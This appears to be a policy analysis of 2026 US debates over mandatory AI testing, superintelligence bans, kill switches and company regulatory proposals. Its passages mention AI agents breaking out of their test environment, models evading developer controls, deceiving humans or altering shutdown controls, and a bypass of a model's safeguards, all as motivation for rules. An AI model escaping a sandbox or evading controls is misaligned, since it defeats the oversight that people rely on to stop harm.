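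The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders to ban AI superintelligence would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and obtain final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action to dissolve a company and cancel its charter.

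The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and automate AI research. Enforcing the ban would require examining models for these traits, so it would need government testers at least as much as a testing law does. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including internal use before release.

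*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's list of traits would outlaw models already in use. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits, and its sponsors have said that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

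This is a strong objection to the drafting. A ban on possessing today's models would cause much more immediate disruption than the policy the sponsors have described, which is a pause on future development and a ban on machines that nobody has yet built. Supporters could meet the objection by defining how much a model must speed up research, or help with a weapon, before the ban applies. That would require agreed thresholds, which neither they nor advocates of approval have.

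A ban in one country would not stop work elsewhere, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach one.

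Sanders has also quoted AI executives in support of slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from Sanders' office. Both men made their support conditional on other countries, so their statements support a treaty more than a pause by the United States alone.

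Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Ro Khanna's proposal

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, took longer to reach this position. *'Slow this thing down'*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders, recounts that at an event with Sanders earlier in 2026 he did not support a moratorium on new data centres and spoke of steering AI instead. In September, after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Khanna said Amodei's proposals did not go "nearly far enough". He argued in the Los Angeles Times' *California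 lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) that companies whose AI broke the law should face liability or criminal punishment.

Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill and announced his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. His main target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that, as Khanna described it to CNBC, the bill would ban models that improve themselves recursively, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

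The agency would license both the training and deployment of models, so officials could intervene months before a finished model was ready to test. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Staff who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

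Khanna said he had drawn on conversations with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted. He also wants a treaty with China that inspectors could verify. As of mid-November he had not introduced the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has his own plan to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to the same survey.

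The backers of a ban disagree about how near the danger is. Khanna told NBC that self-improving AI was "something we don't have the capability to do right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Sanders and Casar say that models can already automate research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, Reason reports. That is well short of AI that develops itself without people, but it makes it harder to define what a ban should cover. A ban might affect no current model if it covered only full self-improvement, but several if it covered "greatly" accelerating research.

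### Marches and a walkout

Pause AI UK, which wants a halt to the development of frontier models, led a march to Downing Street on 21 November. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout in the hundreds, and more than 300 people had marched past AI companies' London offices in February. One marcher wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely. He told reporters that this was separate from his worries about cybersecurity, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. His objection could therefore still apply to a model that passed every hacking test.

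In the United States, a campaign called Irreplaceable organised a "National Walkout to Freeze AI" for 20 October. Its page for the walkout lists partners including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the Women's March. Public Citizen and Humans in Control are also partners. Both had signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards, and they evidently consider that request compatible with urging the public to demand a freeze.

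In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative website, Eastman (2026) dismissed September's protests in San Francisco and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. The London turnout suggests that the movement is small, but it is weak evidence of how many people share the marchers' fears. *PauseAI*, a report in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, was about why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets.

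### Testing as a first step

Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He told Roll Call that his organisation thought "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had signed the Humans First letter, so he was not objecting to strong government powers as such.

Groups that favour a gradual approach have backed narrower bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI all supported the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to his office. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. ControlAI backed it while also campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

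Part of the argument for going gradually is that a Congress that resisted testing would not pass a ban. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in late September that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reported. Casar himself made some allowance for this in November, when he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans.

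A further, practical argument for compulsory testing is that it would give officials trained examiners, access to unreleased models and a record of which test results had preceded real harm. A department enforcing a ban would need all three, and would otherwise have to acquire them while deciding which companies to prosecute.

Supporters of a halt can answer that if AI is already speeding up AI research, a law that begins with testing and adds powers some years later may come too late to control the systems it was meant for. A testing law could also make matters worse if the public took the tests as a sign of safety when officials had no power to act on the results.

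That reply is strongest against proposals that grant only access. It is weaker against the Future of Life Institute's version, which would let officials block a dangerous model from the day the law took effect. But the institute's June proposal dealt with the release of models, and the sponsors of the bans worry at least as much about what happens inside a laboratory before release. To meet their concern, a first step would have to let examiners in during development and give somebody the authority to stop the work.

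## AI companies that accept mandatory testing, with limits

Some of the companies that campaigners want to restrain have asked for compulsory rules. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation of frontier models, and Microsoft's president has since called for regulation in interviews. The plans differ most on whether government staff should do the testing and whether the government may stop a release. OpenAI would accept compulsory government tests but not a government veto over releases. Anthropic would accept giving the government power to block dangerous models, but would rely on private evaluators at first.

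### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The rules would cover only those developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however capable its model was.

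Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developers would publish a summary of the results and, every six months, a report on the risks of all their models. The report would include models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

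Each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

Anthropic's plan would require independent audits, which differ from what most campaigners mean by government testing. Anthropic writes that a government agency would ideally do the evaluator's job and might eventually replace private evaluators, but the law could take effect before that happens. The plan also does not guarantee that an outsider will examine each new model before customers get it, because it requires the evaluator to review the developer regularly.

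Anthropic offers legislators a set of options for giving an agency the power to block AI models. The agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

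Anthropic bases its argument for going this far on the Mythos model. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, points out that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company had supported state laws that make developers describe their safety practices, but it now considers openness alone insufficient. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, Quartz reported. The aircraft comparison has the same weakness as in the Humans First letter, since nobody has agreed on the standard an AI model must meet to pass.

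Anthropic also suggests that legislators could restrain the agency by barring it from acting on its own opinion of a model's risk and by making it go to court for any remedy. In February the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, and the company's lawsuits have produced conflicting rulings, according to MeriTalk. Then the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June led the company to switch off two models, which it restored on 1 July. Given this history, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making officials prove their case to a judge, but the same rule would protect any developer from a hostile administration.

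### The October draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the company confirmed the report. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let officials have a model's release or use stopped only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened either damage above $1 billion or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

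Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. To stop the model, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

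Suppose a covered developer is about to release a model that can find flaws in the software running electricity grids and write working attacks that exploit them. An evaluator concludes that, within weeks of release, criminals could probably use it to black out a large city, causing $3 billion in losses. All the conditions are met, so the evaluator reports to Commerce, Commerce goes to court, and the judge can order the developer to hold the model back. The published accounts of the draft mention no automatic delay during this process, so the developer might release the model before the judge rules.

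Small changes to the example change the result:

- If the evaluator expects one attack on a hospital group, costing $400 million and seriously injuring 30 people, the harm is below both thresholds and the release goes ahead.
- If the model could help a terrorist make a chemical weapon that would kill thousands, the harm is large enough but the cause is not on the list.
- If the model could guide a small team to a dangerous virus over 18 months, the cause is on the list and the harm is large enough. The developer's lawyers could still argue that the danger is not imminent.
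- If the model doubles the speed of the developer's own AI research, Commerce has no case unless it can show that this creates an imminent danger from one of the three causes.

The virus example is the most troubling of these. Building a weapon takes time, and testing before release is useful mainly because it finds the danger while there is still time to act. A judge who read "imminent" strictly could refuse to intervene because the harm was not yet close.

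The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government would therefore need a very serious case to use the power, but it could act before such harm occurs, because the test concerns the harm a model threatens to cause. The July breach of Hugging Face, for instance, would not have been enough on its own, but Commerce could have asked for a suspension if it had evidence that something far worse was about to follow.

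### Whether the draft narrows the June proposal

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in the June framework. Much of the draft matches the framework, including the duties to test, publish and submit to outside evaluation, but its power to stop a model is narrower.

| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls |
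| Grounds for stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who can stop it | An agency, with a court's approval as an option | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Paying evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; shared funding suggested | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
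| State laws | Congress may override some of them if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The draft requires the danger to be imminent and drops the power to act over a missing or inadequate evaluation. These changes matter more than the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, which attracted most of the attention. The figures follow California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the June framework had already recommended that law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under the June framework, an agency could have stopped a developer from releasing more models because the developer had hired a pliant evaluator or denied a good one access. Under the draft, that conduct could break the law without giving anyone grounds to stop the model.

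The payment rule is also weaker than some of the June suggestions. Even if an evaluator's fee does not depend on the result, the developer paying it can hire a different evaluator next year. In June Anthropic called this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggested that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Requiring a judge's approval is less of a retreat from the June framework, which listed it as an option and said legislators could begin with a lighter approach. The draft uses the most cautious of the June options on who may act and adds a stricter test of danger.

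Anthropic's proposal to override state AI laws is only partly at odds with its position in June, when it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes the override as a contradiction, but Anthropic had always allowed for one if Congress passed a law that matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. According to Business Today, the override would cover state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are close to the ones Anthropic had said a federal law might replace. However, the draft does not appear to meet Anthropic's condition on the power to stop a model.

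Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

### OpenAI's government tests without a veto

OpenAI's plan is closer to mandatory government testing in the strict sense. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which the company published on 2 June 2026, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Congress would first have to give the centre permanent legal status, more money, better pay for technical staff and access to classified computers. Mandatory testing would begin only when CAISI had the expertise and capacity to carry it out.

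CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In the electricity-grid example, OpenAI's plan would probably reveal the danger sooner than Anthropic's, because government testers would have to see the model before release. The developer could then publish the testers' warning and sell the model anyway. Bad publicity and the fear of lawsuits might stop it. So might the loss of government customers, because OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. Brad Carson's proposal on government contracts was similar, but it would have required a favourable result.

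*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's close reading of the blueprint, treats the lack of a power to block models as the central issue and contrasts it with Anthropic's answer. Neither company has proposed a law that would have government testers examine every frontier model from the start and let officials stop any that failed.

OpenAI became more insistent after its own agents broke out of their test environment. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, well before release. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He said voluntary commitments were no longer enough, mainly because AI was speeding up AI research.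 *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) also linked the call to the rogue agents.

Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to leave room for openly published models. He also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. That is more ambitious than the June blueprint, but he did not propose giving an official the power to enforce such a standard. He still pointed to the blueprint as the route to a federal law.

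### Google and Microsoft

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes placing an industry body between AI developers and the government. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would fund the AI body, and a federal department would oversee it. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency.

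At first, professional auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. They would work from a standard set of documents. The developer could correct problems before the report was final, and the report would go to the new body in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework. Examinations of the models themselves could become mandatory later, once agreed standards existed.

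This kind of audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it would miss a dangerous model whose developer had fully followed a weak framework. The public would not see the result. Google does support early government access to models with advanced capabilities in sensitive areas, under the voluntary terms of the June order.

Microsoft supported regulation before the recent incidents. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that in May 2023 the company called for a new federal agency and for licences for companies working with the most advanced models. That September its president, Brad Smith, praised a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as "a strong and positive step", according to Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

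Smith's emphasis has varied since then. In February 2026 he said that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By July he was complaining that Washington had begun to regulate AI without transparent rules. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, connects that complaint to abrupt export-control decisions affecting Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft builds products on other developers' models, so it has good reason to fear that an official will withdraw one overnight.

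In October Smith told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that he called for independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology, for shutdown switches, and for a legal duty to report incidents and inform the victims. In September he had told Bloomberg Television that the government might at times need an on-off switch too, and that it made sense to have such switches in several places. He has been less specific than Anthropic or OpenAI about which models the rules should cover and what result should trigger the switch. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in AI safety. Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026) reports that in the Bloomberg interview Smith called companies like Microsoft critical to safety because they make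 the software that controls and monitors AI agents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. Some suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, made this argument about OpenAI's August request to California. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that extra staff, monitoring and review committees could form a "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, while lobbying against SB 53, which it now supports, OpenAI itself had warned the state's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs while young companies often could not.

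The companies reply that their proposals exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal does so explicitly, through revenue and spending thresholds, and Lehane wrote that start-ups and researchers far from the frontier should be left out. This is a good answer for a company with ten employees, but it is less reassuring to one that is approaching $500 million in revenue and trying to catch the leaders, or to anyone who expects legislators to lower the thresholds later. Kimura's warning was partly about rules that might eventually spread to more companies.

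The more serious version of the charge is that the companies are offering mild rules to head off strict ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the strictest had made little progress, while more modest ones that matched what the industry already did had become law. OpenAI wants Congress to build on three of those state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. If Congress did so without adding much, developers would be protected from stricter state rules in return for duties they already largely perform.

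The pattern is consistent with regulatory capture but does not prove it. Legislators may copy industry practice because companies lobbied them, or because it is the only approach anyone has tried. A Punchbowl News report offers more direct evidence that a single developer can affect a bill. According to the financial news service Newsquawk, which relayed the report, three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company that disagrees with a bill may want stronger terms rather than weaker ones.

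Some of the companies' terms are hard to explain as self-protection. Anthropic's June framework would not have made developers who obeyed the federal rules immune from state lawsuits, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability. A company interested only in shielding itself would have asked for both protections. OpenAI also responds reasonably to concerns about concentrated power by arguing that public standards would take some power away from frontier developers, who now largely write their own safety rules. Kimura conceded that the rules might both protect incumbents and be necessary.

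The companies' motives are therefore a poor guide to whether Congress should accept their proposals. A better guide is what each plan would let the government do to the company that wrote it. Under their own plans, Google would face a confidential report, at least at first, and OpenAI would face a public warning that it could ignore. Under its June framework, Anthropic could have lost the right to release a model. Under its October draft it still could, but only after a judge had found an imminent catastrophe.

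Some of the companies' employees want much more than this. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban, a halt that OpenAI has not proposed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would protect staff who report dangers to the authorities. This protection would matter most for models still in internal use, which employees may see months before any evaluator does.

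## The case against compulsory testing

Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted some compulsion, but other technology figures, trade associations and free-market institutes want much less of it or none. The most influential opponent is David Sacks, a venture investor who stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Opponents mostly argue against requiring government approval of AI models, which they call an "FDA for AI" after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Only some of their arguments also apply to a rule that only requires companies to give testers access.

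### How far the opponents go

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects any mandate. He would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits when they fail. Some people close to the White House did not want even a voluntary scheme. When Trump put off signing an earlier version of his order in May, a source told Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*) that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump shortly before he called off the signing, but press accounts do not quote what they told him.

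Others accept testing as long as developers can refuse it. Sacks took this position in June, when he called the shorter, 30-day review period a "game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying new models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, have proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" system, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*). The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed an October proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to rely on NIST standards because they are usually non-binding, but it objected to making an audit a condition of release.

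A third group mainly wants one national rule in place of many state ones. NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed a Tennessee bill, arguing that states should not regulate AI development at all. Sacks also wants "one rulebook". This group may accept some federal duties if Congress overrides state laws in return.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has moved towards such a bargain. He once called proposals for federal AI standards and certification "busy-body bureaucracy" and "a wolf in sheep's clothing", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. He proposed the SANDBOX Act instead, which would let companies try out AI products with some rules relaxed. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products and would block some state laws, according to Reuters'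 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### Delay and the race with China

Sacks's best-known argument has three premises:

- America's lead over China is short.
- Government review would hold back American models while Chinese developers carried on.
- Losing the lead would do more harm than the review would prevent.

Sacks concludes that the United States should not make developers wait for officials. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in June, according to Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building what a website's users see). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, blaming American bans on data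 centres and the push for government approval of new models (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Other opponents support the second premise with the records of existing agencies. Safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), while developers often build a model in months. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) makes the same complaint about the FDA's handling of promising medicines. Mike Sexton of the centre-left think tank Third Way wants mandatory vetting but concedes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that agencies like the FDA can take years to act.

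The best reply to concerns about delay is a deadline, such as the 60-day limit that the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would put on the NSA's review. Sixty days would still be between a fifth and a third of the lead that Sacks describes. But the developer could train its next model while the NSA examined the finished one, so a later release would not necessarily slow research. A fixed wait would also delay every release by about the same amount, and the delays would add up only if developers needed the income or user feedback from one model to build the next.

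Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers are close, but not that American rules helped them catch up, since no testing law was in force. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida that warns against vetting, points out that Chinese companies also face controls at home, where the government can veto the AI products its citizens use. But that veto did not stop Moonshot from releasing a model that foreigners could use, and American regulators could not stop it either.

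The argument about delay is strong against requiring approval without a deadline. It is much weaker against requiring developers to give testers access while they prepare a launch. Sacks welcomed the 30-day period, which suggests that he sees the difference. The argument would succeed against mandatory testing in general only if tests delayed releases even when officials could not block them, and if the lost weeks mattered enough in the race to outweigh the dangers that the testers found.

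### Voluntary review that developers can't refuse

Sacks also told Trump in May that voluntary vetting could act as a licensing system and that a future administration might easily make it compulsory, according to a Politico report relayed in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August he called a proposed industry regulator a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, is also the model for Google's plan. Sacks expects such a body to begin with voluntary standards and tests that Congress later writes into law.

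He argues that developers cannot safely refuse a request to test because they need the government's goodwill for contracts and exports. Once officials have a working process and companies have adapted to it, making testing compulsory takes little more than a change of wording. A voluntary programme therefore either already works as a licence or soon will.

Events in June gave this argument some support. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 partners that officials had approved. One senior AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

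Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). He calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that nobody outside the government knows what makes a model too dangerous to release. He adds that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case does not support this. Anthropic said that it had worked with officials to test the model and received assurances that it was safe. The government restricted it anyway, after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Meta, which had no testing agreement at the time, received only emailed requests. The danger in the Fable case is that officials can act outside the testing system, even against a developer that has cooperated.

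Supporters of a mandate draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Sexton says the government can already veto releases in practice, and that a law would replace decisions based on relationships with a predictable process. Londoño partly agrees. He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but says even such a system would require officials to publish reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to write a narrow law with checks on regulators. His evidence therefore supports a limited statute at least as well as it supports no testing. The statute would also have to restrict the use of export controls against models, or officials could use those controls to bypass it.

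A later president might find it harder to make testing mandatory than Sacks fears. Ball argues that the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. If he is right, the president would need Congress to pass a law. But Biden's reporting rule and the June export controls both relied on existing laws, so a president can do a good deal without new legislation.

Even if voluntary testing leads to compulsory testing, that is an objection only if compulsory testing is bad policy, and Sacks needs one of the other arguments to establish that. This argument can show by itself that an informal system may have the drawbacks of licensing without its legal protections.

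### Updates and fixes

The Center for Data Innovation warns that requiring approval would "discourage iteration and experimentation". This could affect safety as well as innovation. Developers change models after release, sometimes to repair faults. If every changed version has to pass a review first, the faulty version may stay in use for longer, even though the developer already knows how to make it safer.

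The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require a review before a model's first release and again after "substantial modifications", MeriTalk reports. The second review could delay safety fixes. Suppose a developer learns that a certain wording makes its model write malicious software, and retrains the model to refuse within two days. The developer could release the fix immediately if the retraining did not count as substantial, but otherwise might have to wait 30 or even 60 days. During that time, it could either leave the old version available to criminals or withdraw it and cut off all its legitimate customers.

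Congress could answer the objection with an exception that lets developers release urgent repairs first and have them tested afterward. The exception would need careful drafting, because retraining can have unintended effects and a developer could describe a more capable model as a repair. One solution would be to run the same hacking and weapons tests on the old and new versions, and require a full review only if the new one does markedly better.

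This argument applies only to rules that delay a release. A rule requiring developers to submit each new version for testing, with no waiting period, would not delay repairs. For the argument to succeed against a particular approval bill, opponents would have to show that the bill's definition of a substantial change covers ordinary repairs and that the bill has no emergency route.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in a news item that Encode AI reposted that extra barriers to release would not address the models companies use internally, and would keep the public and independent experts from accessing them for longer. This is an argument against requiring approval at release, but it could also support bringing government testers in sooner.

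### Compliance costs, investment and open models

Lyons argues that small companies cannot absorb the cost of complying with pre-release rules as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI can, so some start-ups would stay out of the market, leaving fewer competitors and less innovation. He adds that models would become more alike because companies would design them to meet the licence's requirements. Sacks has accused Anthropic of wanting this outcome. In March he described its "regulatory capture strategy" as a system in which companies must ask Washington for permission to release models, though he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026)).

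Vague rules would add to the cost of testing. NetChoice objected to SB 315, a state bill, arguing that no auditor can certify that a company poses "no unreasonable risk" when nobody has defined "unreasonable", and that such an audit becomes "theater".

The usual reply to the cost argument is to exempt small developers, as Anthropic proposes, though this does not help a company just above the threshold. The argument applies to mandatory testing even without an approval requirement, because developers must still provide staff and secure access for the testers. It succeeds only if those costs are large compared with the cost of building a frontier model, and if no reasonable threshold could exempt the companies that would struggle to pay them.

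Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor who appears with Sacks on the *All-In* podcast, predicted that excessive rules would make foreign investment in the United States "go off of a cliff", and compared them with China's crackdown on its own technology companies. But moving abroad would not necessarily free a company from the rules. Sexton's proposal would cover any developer that wanted to release a frontier model in the United States, so a company that moved would still be covered unless it gave up its American customers.

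The magazine Reason argued that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would discourage people from advancing AI, because officials could nationalise a technology they judged dangerous enough (Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026)). This objection is to seizing models, so it would not apply to a law that only required tests.

Sacks fears that regulators will require open and closed models to meet the same standards, and that open models will be "shut off" because they cannot meet them. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can monitor users and withdraw the model after release, but the developer of an open model can do neither once the model is published.

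Testers can examine an open model before publication just as they can a closed one, so Sacks's objection applies mainly to approval rules that require monitoring or withdrawal. Still, a law that let the government block releases would affect open developers more severely, even if the same rules applied to everyone. If a closed model failed a test, its maker might offer it only to a few trusted partners, the way Anthropic released Mythos, but an open developer would have to keep its model closed to do the same.

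### Political control and prior restraint

The free-speech argument builds on the power that approval gives officials:

- An official who can withhold approval controls a company's income from its new model.
- Officials can use that control to punish a company or influence what its models say.
- The First Amendment protects what AI models say and the choices developers make in designing them.
- The Constitution therefore forbids a general approval requirement, or permits one only in rare cases.

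Some evidence supports the first two premises. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions. Sexton, who supports vetting, writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but was treated very differently. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. He does not prove a political motive, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government never publicly explained why it treated the two models differently.

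The legal objection is that requiring government approval would be a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak or publish. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. They are more willing to let the government punish unlawful speech, such as defamation, after publication. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a news outlet that government control of model releases could violate the principle against prior restraint.

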